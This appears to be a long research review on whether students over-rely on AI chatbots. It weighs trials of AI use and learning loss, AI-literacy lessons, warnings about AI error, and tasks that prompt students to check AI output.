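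These results are closely related to overreliance but don't measure it directly. A total score doesn't separate the mistakes people made by accepting ChatGPT's wrong answers from those they made by rejecting its correct ones. The size of the overestimate also depends on the model. Someone who accepted every answer from a model that is right 97% of the time would score above 19 out of 20, so an estimate of 17 would be too low. The same uncritical acceptance can therefore make a person look overconfident with one model and underconfident with another.

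People with higher AI literacy, particularly more technical knowledge, were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. This seems to contradict the idea that people who understand AI will be better at recognising its mistakes.

However, people rated their own AI literacy, as in the Python experiment, so the finding may be about AI self-efficacy. People who tend to rate themselves highly are likely to report both strong AI skills and a high test score. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire after the problems, so believing they had done well could have made them feel more skilled with AI. Another reason for caution about self-ratings is that in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI and self-monitoring skills didn't predict how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, or how well they did.

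People who use AI don't always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many items they would get right on a six-item final test. One group had worked without AI and four had worked with it under different conditions. All five groups did better than they predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 points on average, and the group with ordinary AI help by 0.53. This second group was slightly more optimistic, as in the Aalto experiments, but the five groups did not differ significantly overall.

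An overall estimate also doesn't show whether people know which of their answers to doubt. A student who is 95% sure of her right answers and 80% sure of her wrong ones is overconfident, but she still knows which answers to check first. *Designing Against Deskilling* measured this by how often a person gave a right answer a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where guessing would produce 50%. The average was 75% for people who had worked without AI and 70% for those with ordinary AI help, again with no significant difference between groups. AI use may therefore raise people's overall confidence too high without greatly reducing their ability to tell which answers are weak.

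### High trust combined with high confidence

Trust and academic confidence often go together, with a correlation of 0.53 in Hu's survey. If both follow normal curves, about two-thirds of students with above-average trust would also have above-average confidence. Hu's model predicts that a student one standard deviation above average in both will be about 0.59 standard deviations above average in continued use, compared with 0.31 for a student equally high in trust alone.

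It is also unclear whether trust leads to confidence or the reverse. Hu assumes that trust in ChatGPT raises academic confidence, but a model in which confidence raises trust fitted participants' answers almost as well. Students who use ChatGPT more don't necessarily accept more of its errors. A student may use it every day because she can tell which answers to discard.

A student who has already worked out an answer has reason to switch to the AI's if she trusts it highly, and reason to keep her own if she is highly confident in the subject. Her choice should depend on which attitude is stronger and how carefully she examines the disagreement. But if she opens the chatbot before attempting the problem, she has no answer of her own to keep. Her confidence may then protect her only if she knows enough to notice errors, and it could do harm if she assumes she would have spotted any mistake.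 Subject confidence may therefore protect students less in everyday coursework than in experiments that make them answer first.

None of the studies discussed here tests whether students with both high trust and high self-efficacy accept more wrong output than others. The Python experiment comes closest, but it reported the two attitudes separately and measured trust only afterwards.

A proper test would first measure students' trust, academic self-efficacy, AI self-efficacy and actual knowledge of the subject, then count how many planted errors each student accepted. If the combination of high trust and high confidence had an extra effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.15, researchers would need about 350 students for an 80% chance of detecting it.

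## Does using AI for academic work make students more reliant over time?

Several randomised trials have found that students who have AI do their work end up knowing less than students who do it themselves. Others have found no effect or a gain, particularly when students use AI for explanations and study for just as long. There is much less evidence on whether students who use AI for months come to accept more of its mistakes.

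### Why a survey can't answer this

Heavy users of AI may have differed from light users before they started using it. Suppose a university has 100 weaker students who would each score 50 in an exam without AI and 100 stronger students who would each score 80, and that using AI doesn't change these scores. If 80 of the weaker students and 40 of the stronger ones use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 60 and the others 72.5. Anyone who saw only these averages might conclude that AI had lowered the heavy users' scores by 12.5 marks.

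Cause and effect can also be reversed if students turn to AI because they have already fallen behind or are short of time, as may be the case in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey. If stronger students use AI more, that difference can also hide harm from its use.

Random assignment deals with both problems. Researchers decide by lot who may use AI, then test everyone without it. The alternative is to follow the same students over time and estimate a lagged effect:

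D₂ = a + b·D₁ + c·U₁

Here D₁ and D₂ are a student's dependence on AI at the start and end of a term, and U₁ is how much she used it at the start. If c is positive, heavier users became more dependent than students who began equally dependent but used AI less. A second equation, predicting later use from earlier dependence, would test whether dependence leads to heavier use. Studies that repeatedly measure students' trust, use and dependence are hard to find.

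### Trials that found a loss

The best-known trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly 1,000 pupils into three groups for maths practice. One group had textbooks and notes, another had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and the third had a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

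The plain chatbot raised pupils' practice marks by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. In an exam without AI, however, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, or about five marks out of 100. The guarded version avoided most of this harm, but its users did only about as well in the exam as the textbook group, despite their larger gains in practice.

A trial with a much longer delay found a larger loss among university students. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business undergraduates in Brazil two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT as they liked, while the other half had to use lecture notes, library databases and ordinary web searches. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of questions right and the other group got 68.5%, a difference of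 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though similar numbers came from each group. Barcaui didn't monitor whether the comparison group avoided AI. If some of those students used it, the true difference may be larger. A bigger problem is that Barcaui assigned each student one topic but divided the test evenly among all the topics, so it is unclear how much of the test covered what a student had prepared.

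Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the trial can't show this because nobody tested the students when they finished studying. The 100% starting point for both groups in the published forgetting curves is an assumption. It seems likely that the ChatGPT group learned less in the first place, because they spent 3.2 hours on the task and the others spent 5.8.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. They paid American adults to solve fraction problems and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution, so these participants could type "answer?" and get the right one. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

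In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last problems and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. That removed 43 people from the comparison group and only six from the AI group, whose weaker members could pass with the chatbot's help. A second experiment with 585 people screened everyone before anyone could use the AI. The gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the comparison group 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance.

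The difference between the groups probably arose because the comparison group had just practiced and the AI group hadn't. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make anyone forget fractions. Some participants may also have lost interest when an easy task suddenly became hard, especially since their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the chatbot but said they never used it did best, at 89%. The chatbot can't have helped them, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same may be true of those who asked for hints, so the hints may not be why they did better than those who asked for answers.

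### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those did.

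Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, although a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The immediate gain is also a little doubtful because more students in the AI group broke the rules during that test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the later test.

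A week after the first session, the AI group also wrote slightly better essays without AI, by 0.24 standard deviations. This result is less secure because Contractor and Reyes had reported in a July 2026 version of the paper that essay quality changed little.

How students used AI seems to have mattered. The Middlebury students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted first essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison group's, but a week later, writing alone, they did no better. Only about six students used ChatGPT purely in this way, and because they chose to, they may have cared less about the topic to begin with. Fan and colleagues, whose experiment Hossain and Nawmi describe, also found that AI improved students' essays but not their knowledge.

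Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other randomised trials that tested students without AI afterwards. Some of these found almost no effect. In a trial by Bassner and colleagues in Munich, ChatGPT improved programming students' work on a Java exercise, but not their marks on a supervised test. Franco and colleagues found that students at the University of Nottingham had much the same average exam result whether they studied Esperanto with or without ChatGPT. In a trial by Hou and colleagues, unguided AI use made little difference to students reviewing construction engineering.

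The table covers only ordinary, unguided chatbots. Effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that people who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it.

| Trial | Participants | Time before the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates, 85 tested | 45 days | −0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | None | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school pupils | Same session | −0.19 |
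| Bassner and colleagues | 275 undergraduates | After the exercise | −0.01 |
| Franco and colleagues | 572 students | Same session | 0.04 |
| Hou and colleagues | 95 undergraduates | After studying | 0.09 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | None | 0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 205 of the same undergraduates | One week | 0.21 |

Across the 14 trials, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This average is a poor guide to what happens when students use a chatbot on their own, because it includes purpose-built tutors and teacher-led lessons and leaves out Barcaui's trial. If every trial counted equally, adding Barcaui's would lower the average to about 0.13.

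Averages of this kind have already misled people. A 2025 paper by Wang and Fan combined 51 studies and reported large learning gains from ChatGPT, but the Nature Portfolio journal that published it has since retracted it. The editor cited discrepancies in the analysis, according to the National Education Policy Center (NEPC).

### Time saved and learning lost

Study time probably explains part of the disagreement between the trials. At Middlebury, both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task because there was little else to do in the laboratory, and the AI group spent more of that time reading and searching and less writing. Barcaui's students could stop once they had a presentation ready, and those with ChatGPT spent about half as long as those without it. If learning rose in proportion to hours, the ChatGPT group would have had to learn 1.8 times as fast to match the other group.

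Study time may not explain the whole gap. When Barcaui compared students who had studied for similar lengths of time, the gap narrowed from 11 to 6.5 percentage points. This comparison is only suggestive, because students chose how long to study after learning which group they were in. Contractor and Reyes accept that their result doesn't mean AI will raise learning in ordinary coursework, where many students use it to save time.

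In the largest study of ordinary use, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary school pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. During that time, the share who had used AI rose from almost none to about 80%. They compared the change in each pupil's marks after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it. This controls for any lasting difference between the two groups, such as ability.

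Within about six months of starting to use AI, pupils' homework marks had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their marks in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Losses in entrance exams built up more slowly, reaching 24% for high school and 18% for college among pupils who had used AI for two years or more.

The comparison would still be misleading if pupils tended to start using AI just as something else went wrong, such as a loss of interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues make a good case against this. Users' and non-users' marks had moved together before the users started, and only five pupils who weren't using AI ever saw their marks fall by more than 20% over six months. Pupils in the top third on earlier exams were also slightly more likely to take up AI than those in the bottom third.

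Even so, the losses are surprisingly large. A 20% fall is 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average marks, or about 0.7 standard deviations of marks in a single subject. Even the smaller figure is several times the loss in the Turkish trial. Pupils also reported for themselves when they had started using AI, sometimes years later. The entrance-exam figures are weaker evidence still, because they depend on pupils who started by mid-2023, when few others were using AI and the tools were much worse. The direction of the result is more believable than its size until researchers find the same thing elsewhere.

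Most of the loss in exam performance occurred among the 81% of users who appeared to be having AI do their homework. They finished it faster than the fastest pupils without AI and got high marks. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users performed about as well as them in exams, and their earlier marks hadn't been unusually good. This fits the Middlebury results, though pupils who choose to spend longer on homework may also be more conscientious in other ways.

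*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports similar findings over a longer period. It covers millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform during the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI could answer more or less easily, and supervised with unsupervised work, and concludes that AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students built.

The Chinese losses became smaller as AI spread. After five months of use, pupils' exam marks were down about 25% in early 2023 but about 16% in mid-2025. Pupils or their teachers may have been learning to use AI less harmfully. The evidence that AI can reduce learning is fairly strong, but the harm depends on whether students hand over the work and what they do with the time they save.

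### Sixty-seven people and the news

The study most often cited as evidence that AI weakens judgement tested people on news, not coursework. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 British and American adults, with an average age of 40, to judge whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged four new items without it.

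Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy on fake items dropped by about 26 points, while accuracy on real ones barely changed.

This doesn't show misplaced trust. Rani and colleagues had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants who followed its advice were nearly always right to do so. Participants judged the new items without the chatbot, so those judgments don't show misplaced trust in it either.

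The study also does not clearly show that people lost the ability to spot fakes. If they had, their accuracy should also have fallen at the start of later sessions, before they used the chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower there by week four, but that fall could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall after AI use reflects short-term dependence or fatigue. But the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, which by a rough calculation could also be due to chance.

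The study had no group that judged the news for four weeks without AI, so tiredness, boredom or harder items could explain the results. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* says that "some people got worse the more they used AI chatbots". But everyone attended the same three sessions, so the study didn't compare heavier use with lighter use. A safer conclusion is that three sessions with a persuasive chatbot didn't teach people to spot fake news for themselves.

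Participants' own accounts don't settle whether they became more reliant on AI. Rani and colleagues classed 14 people as becoming dependent on the AI and eight as becoming more sceptical of it, but they quote the same participant as an example of both. That participant admitted to being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts.

### Does experience teach students when to doubt AI?

None of these trials had students use AI for a period and then tested whether they accepted more planted errors than students who had not used it. There is therefore no good evidence that academic use makes students more willing to accept wrong output. Experience could make them less willing if they learn where the tool fails.

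In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of programming students said their trust in GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had risen after they first used it, and 16.9% said it had fallen. After extended use, a smaller share reported a rise and a larger share reported a fall. Students may have started with too favourable an impression and later met Copilot's mistakes, or they may have grown tired of the tool. Their ratings don't show whether they became better at rejecting bad code.

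At the end of a randomised experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had raised their marks on the final test, or would have raised them. Students who hadn't been allowed AI expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, whereas those who had been allowed it estimated 3.0 points, close to the real figure of 3.9. One session with access to AI had apparently made students' expectations much more realistic.

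More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so ordinary experience evidently hadn't done this for the group without access. Using AI for a task and then sitting a test on it soon afterwards may have helped, and coursework seldom provides that. The close match may also be partly luck, because both groups thought they had got about 37% of the questions right when the average was 51%. Students who know how much AI helps them learn may still not know which of its answers are wrong.

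In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT over an academic year. When an answer failed, students rephrased the question, added context or started again. Ammari and colleagues call the ability to diagnose and recover from such failures "repair literacy", and argue that students acquire it through use rather than teaching.

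That is plausible for failures students can see, such as code that doesn't run or an answer to the wrong question. But students won't ask ChatGPT to correct a false date they don't notice in a fluent paragraph, and in a chat log it looks the same as a correct one. The logs also miss any checking students did in a textbook or another browser tab. They can show that students learned to get better answers from ChatGPT, but not whether they believed fewer false ones.

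What students learn about a chatbot's accuracy from using it therefore depends on how many of its errors they notice. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and a student notices half of those errors. It will seem to her to be right 90% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. Another thousand answers will make her more certain of the 90% figure but won't correct it, unless she starts checking the answers or someone marks her work and shows her what she missed.

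## Does teaching students about AI improve their judgement of it?

Teaching could show students AI mistakes that they would miss if they learned from experience alone. The few experiments so far suggest that reading about AI's weaknesses makes students more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lessons in which students practise judging AI output have had more encouraging results, but the studies of them have weaknesses. Hardly anyone has tested whether the effects last longer than a few days.

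### A four-minute text

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school. Nineteen were randomly chosen to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its main risks and limitations, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. The taught group read for 4.3 minutes on average and the control group for 0.9.

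Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles written for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Pupils decided whether to use that answer, and if they declined, they chose from four other answers.

Overall, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The table gives the results by group. Puppart and Aru don't report d′ (how well pupils told right answers from wrong ones) or c (how reluctant they were to accept any answer), but both can be roughly estimated by treating each group's averages as if they came from one pupil.

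| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

The share of right answers that pupils rejected rose from 19.1% to 36.8%, a statistically significant increase. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but that change was not statistically significant. The text seems to have made pupils more cautious about all answers without helping them tell which were wrong.

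Even this reading is tentative because there were so few pupils. The 95% confidence interval for accepted wrong answers runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the text could have helped considerably or done some harm. The apparent halving of d′ could also easily be due to chance, and the shift towards caution is of borderline statistical significance.

The simplest explanation is still that the text made pupils more cautious about ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because pupils should then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. Pupils did accept fewer, by seven points, but the group was too small to show whether that fall was real.

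Pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that fast thinking contributes to overreliance. However, pupils who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them (0.35), so slower pupils may simply have been harder to convince.

Pupils gained very little by doubting ChatGPT. After rejecting a wrong answer, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. If both groups were equally good at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, the taught pupils would have solved about 3.2 of the eight puzzles on average and the others about 3.8. The test exaggerates the harm of caution, because pupils who rejected a right answer could no longer choose it, whereas a student who doubts a right answer in coursework can still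 work it out independently.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on a model's wrong advice after reading that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. People could use that warning to judge when to doubt the model, whereas a general account of AI's mistakes gives a pupil little help with a particular puzzle. Puppart and Aru also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so brevity alone doesn't explain the Estonian result.

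### A two-hour workshop

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tried a longer and more practical lesson. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then discussed faulty answers as a class. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

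Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended the workshop each worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers, though nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was good | 74.4% | 79.2% |
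| Used the suggested prompt when it was poor | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, in that their verdicts depended more on whether the prompt had been good. This is the best evidence in either school study that teaching helped pupils tell good answers from bad ones. However, the comparison includes only the problems on which pupils used the suggested prompt. Workshop pupils used fewer of the poor prompts, so the problems left in each group may not be comparable.

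The results for prompts are less clear. Pupils who took the workshop used fewer suggested prompts overall than those who didn't, but Clerc and colleagues couldn't show that the reduction was larger for poor prompts than for good ones (p = 0.228). They also measured how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones. The average d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The workshop pupils may therefore have become more cautious here too.

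Caution harmed the workshop pupils less than it harmed the Estonian pupils. Pupils who had not taken the workshop gave worse answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils did not, perhaps because they had practised writing prompts. Doubting AI helps students only if they can then do something better, which the workshop may have taught them to do.

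The study has serious weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Twenty-seven workshop pupils missed the test, and those who took it may have been more diligent. The analysis also treats classmates as independent of each other, although they share teachers, so the results are less certain than the published figures suggest.

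The French workshop took nearly 30 times as long as the Estonian text, and pupils practised instead of just reading. The tests also differed. The Estonian pupils could only accept or reject a screenshot, so knowing how to write better prompts or ask follow-up questions couldn't have helped them. The French pupils could do both in their test, but nobody counted how many wrong answers they accepted. We therefore can't tell whether length, practice or the choice of test explains the French pupils' better result.

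Students' ratings of their own learning aren't a substitute for such tests, because the French pupils' self-ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour. The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely but rejected more of its correct answers. Self-ratings are still a common measure. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* reports that 139 students' average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.57 to 4.23 after a course, but that increase doesn't show that they could spot a wrong diagnosis.

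### Telling people to be sceptical

A simpler approach is to tell people to be wary of AI. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people, 61 of them students at Paderborn University in Germany. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had learned from examples, while others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-made. They worked alone in the first session, then received advice that supposedly came from an AI in the second. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except during a middle stretch when its accuracy fell in steps to about 45%.

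The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make mistakes. They also told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

A specific warning worked better in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). They asked 175 university students to imagine they were doctors and classify tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI's advice was wrong for 10 of 60 samples, always those with 40% dark cells. One group read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

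The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's advice, and d′ and c are again calculated from group averages. Vicente and Matute's figures for correct advice come from the equally difficult samples with 60% dark cells.

| Study | Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau | Information only | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |
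| Peters and Scharlau | Told to be cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |
| Vicente and Matute | No accuracy figure | 95% | 29% | 2.20 | −0.55 |
| Vicente and Matute | Told "20% wrong" | 93% | 13% | 2.60 | −0.17 |

Telling people to be cautious made almost no difference in the German study. Peters and Scharlau compared each person's performance with and without advice, and found that the group told to be cautious gained slightly less from correct advice. Everyone knew that the AI could make mistakes, so the study only compared a mild warning with a stronger one.

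Bad advice had a clearer effect on people's attitudes than the instruction did. According to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, trust fell as the advice got worse and did not fully recover when it improved.

In the Spanish-language study by Vicente and Matute, the warning seems to have made students more cautious and more discerning. They followed less of the wrong advice, while their performance with right advice barely changed. Students who read "80% correct" fell between the warned and uninformed groups, following 20% of the wrong advice. The evidence is a little weaker than the averages suggest, because the warned and uninformed groups differed clearly only in the second half of the assisted task.

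The two studies probably disagree because one task was easier to check than the other. Vicente and Matute's students had practised their task and could usually see which colour was more common, so a warning only had to make them look. Someone judging whether a face is real can look closely and still not know. A warning may therefore help a student notice a total that doesn't add up, but not an invented date.

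Vicente and Matute also found that knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't ensure good decisions. The uninformed students followed more of the wrong advice than any other group. Yet when they estimated afterwards how much of the advice had been wrong, their answer of 22.3% was closer to the true 16.7% than the warned group's 27.3%.

Less specific warnings may also help, though not enough to make a biased AI harmless. In a second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In a third experiment, people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who classified the samples without it.

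### Practising on known errors

The best evidence that training can help people tell real content from AI-generated content comes from a half-hour lesson on AI images for US government analysts. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues had 32 analysts judge 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones after it. Average accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, so the analysts hadn't simply become more suspicious.

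The lesson pointed out flaws in examples, warned against relying on any single clue, and had analysts apply what they learned to new images. Every analyst took the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the first 40 images.

Kamali and colleagues describe other training that worked less well. Chen and colleagues' lessons raised accuracy on AI-made faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Bray and colleagues found no significant benefit from a written checklist without examples or feedback. As in the two school studies, reading advice helped less than working through examples. Judging text is harder because a false sentence may have no visible flaw.

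In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025), 109 Greek pupils aged 16 took an eight-hour course in which they asked ChatGPT questions it was known to get wrong and looked up the right answers. They then searched for errors in its text on subjects they chose.

In interviews with 36 of the pupils, many said they now preferred to ask ChatGPT about things they already knew, so they could notice mistakes. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". Seven still expected to learn new things from ChatGPT without questioning its answers.

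Epistemic safeguarding is sensible, but a pupil who asks a chatbot only about familiar subjects can catch more errors without getting any better at judging answers about unfamiliar ones. She also gives up help where she has most to learn, though she could use the chatbot there and check its answers against a textbook. Only nine of the pupils talked about the need to verify the chatbot's answers, and some of them noted that this takes time.

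The interviews also suggest that students can misunderstand warnings. All 21 pupils who were worried about accuracy had read ChatGPT's on-screen notice that it can make mistakes, but 20 thought this probably meant errors in calculations rather than false facts. A notice with an example of an invented source might be clearer.

The Greek study had no comparison group and did not test whether pupils accepted fewer errors afterwards. The interviews took place at the end of the course, when its message was fresh, so pupils may have described what they intended to do rather than what they would do under a deadline.

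Lessons built around errors can also give students too low an opinion of AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 people, those who saw more errors in AI-made diagrams used the AI less. Using it less is reasonable if the errors people see are typical, but if a teacher shows ten hand-picked failures, students can't tell how often AI is right. Puppart and Aru recommend also teaching students which tasks AI does well, which would at least make the examples more representative.

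Telling students to check everything could instead make them trust AI too much. *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* (2026) argues that students who check a good model will rarely find anything wrong, so their trust will grow with each check. Greater trust is justified if the model is reliable on their work, but students may extend that trust to tasks the model does badly, or overlook the errors that are hardest to check.

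### Teaching how AI works

Teachers could instead explain the technology well enough for students to predict where it will fail. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, propose making calibrated trust an explicit aim of lessons on machine learning, in which software learns from examples. Under their ICE-T framework, pupils might sort animal cards by hand, draw their sorting rules as a branching diagram, and then write the rules as code. They would start with a ready-made game, modify it and then create their own, learning to explain why the system behaves as it does. The researchers hope pupils will then treat an error as information about the system's limits, not as a reason to reject it altogether.

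Haritz and colleagues claim that familiarity with AI improves the calibration of trust only up to a point. They say novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best calibrated trust, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. They call this pattern consistent but cite only one study for it. The Aalto study found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, which is compatible with the pattern but doesn't show that they accepted more wrong answers.

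The authors acknowledge that nobody has tested whether ICE-T improves calibration. They also cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. Being able to adjust the output makes people less likely to reject useful advice, but the research doesn't show that it makes them better at recognising bad advice.

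It is also unclear how much a simple system can teach students about a chatbot. A student can trace every step that leads a set of sorting rules to misclassify a whale as a fish, but can't do the same when a large language model gives a false date. Understanding the general principle may still help, because a student who knows that a chatbot generates plausible continuations of text has some idea why it invents references, and may check those first.

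Researchers have tried to teach users about more specific weaknesses by identifying groups of questions that a model tends to get wrong and describing them. *Teaching People LLM’s Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) says that this approach has not fully succeeded in reducing overreliance. The descriptions would also need regular updating, because a new model may have different weaknesses.

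Another way to teach the principle is to have people act it out. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did, with average scores of 55.2 and 51.4. Trust in AI fell in both groups, so learning how a model works may not have caused the drop.

### Do the effects last?

The Estonian pupils started the puzzles straight after reading, and the French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, but students need to remember such lessons for much longer. Research on news suggests the benefit may fade. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell it from real news by 26.5%, but the effect didn't persist. *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed* reports on a longer course, with eight weeks of AI lessons in a primary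 school, but the pupils weren't tested later to see what they had retained.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) reports a trial that included a delayed test, with 480 vocational students in 24 classes in Chongqing, China. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions on career decisions, some classes used AI, some learned a five-step method for making decisions, some did both and some did neither. In the method, students define the decision, review the evidence, compare alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then decide and update. Teachers gradually withdrew the prompts that guided students through these steps.

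The classes that had used AI then judged the same ten pieces of prepared AI advice without those prompts. Some of the advice was right, while some contained factual errors, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked enough information. This comes close to testing judgement of both right and wrong advice after repeated practice, which the earlier studies did not do.

Xiong registered the trial only after it had finished, and the registry entry gives no results. The results will be harder to interpret because the two AI groups, each with 120 students, completed the advice test at different rates: 114 students in the group that learned the method did so, but only 103 in the other. The scoring adds another difficulty, because students had to explain their decisions adequately to get credit. Those who had learned the method could therefore score higher by explaining themselves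 better, without rejecting any more bad advice. The delayed test measured how well students made decisions without AI, so it can't show whether any improvement in judging AI advice lasted.

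## Which learning tasks and tools lead students to check AI output?

Lessons about AI only work if students remember the advice when they use a chatbot on their own. Teachers and designers can instead build checking into the task or the tool. In laboratory experiments, adults accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software slowed them down or when the AI's answers were easier to verify. Trials with students have mostly measured trust or exam marks, so there is less evidence on whether these changes make students check more.

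### Answering first

Students who write their own answer before consulting AI can compare the two, and any disagreement gives them a reason to check. In this kind of task, the teacher has students answer a question and explain their reasoning without AI, then lets them use it and asks them to note what they changed and why. This takes longer, and students who know too little to attempt the question may gain nothing from trying.

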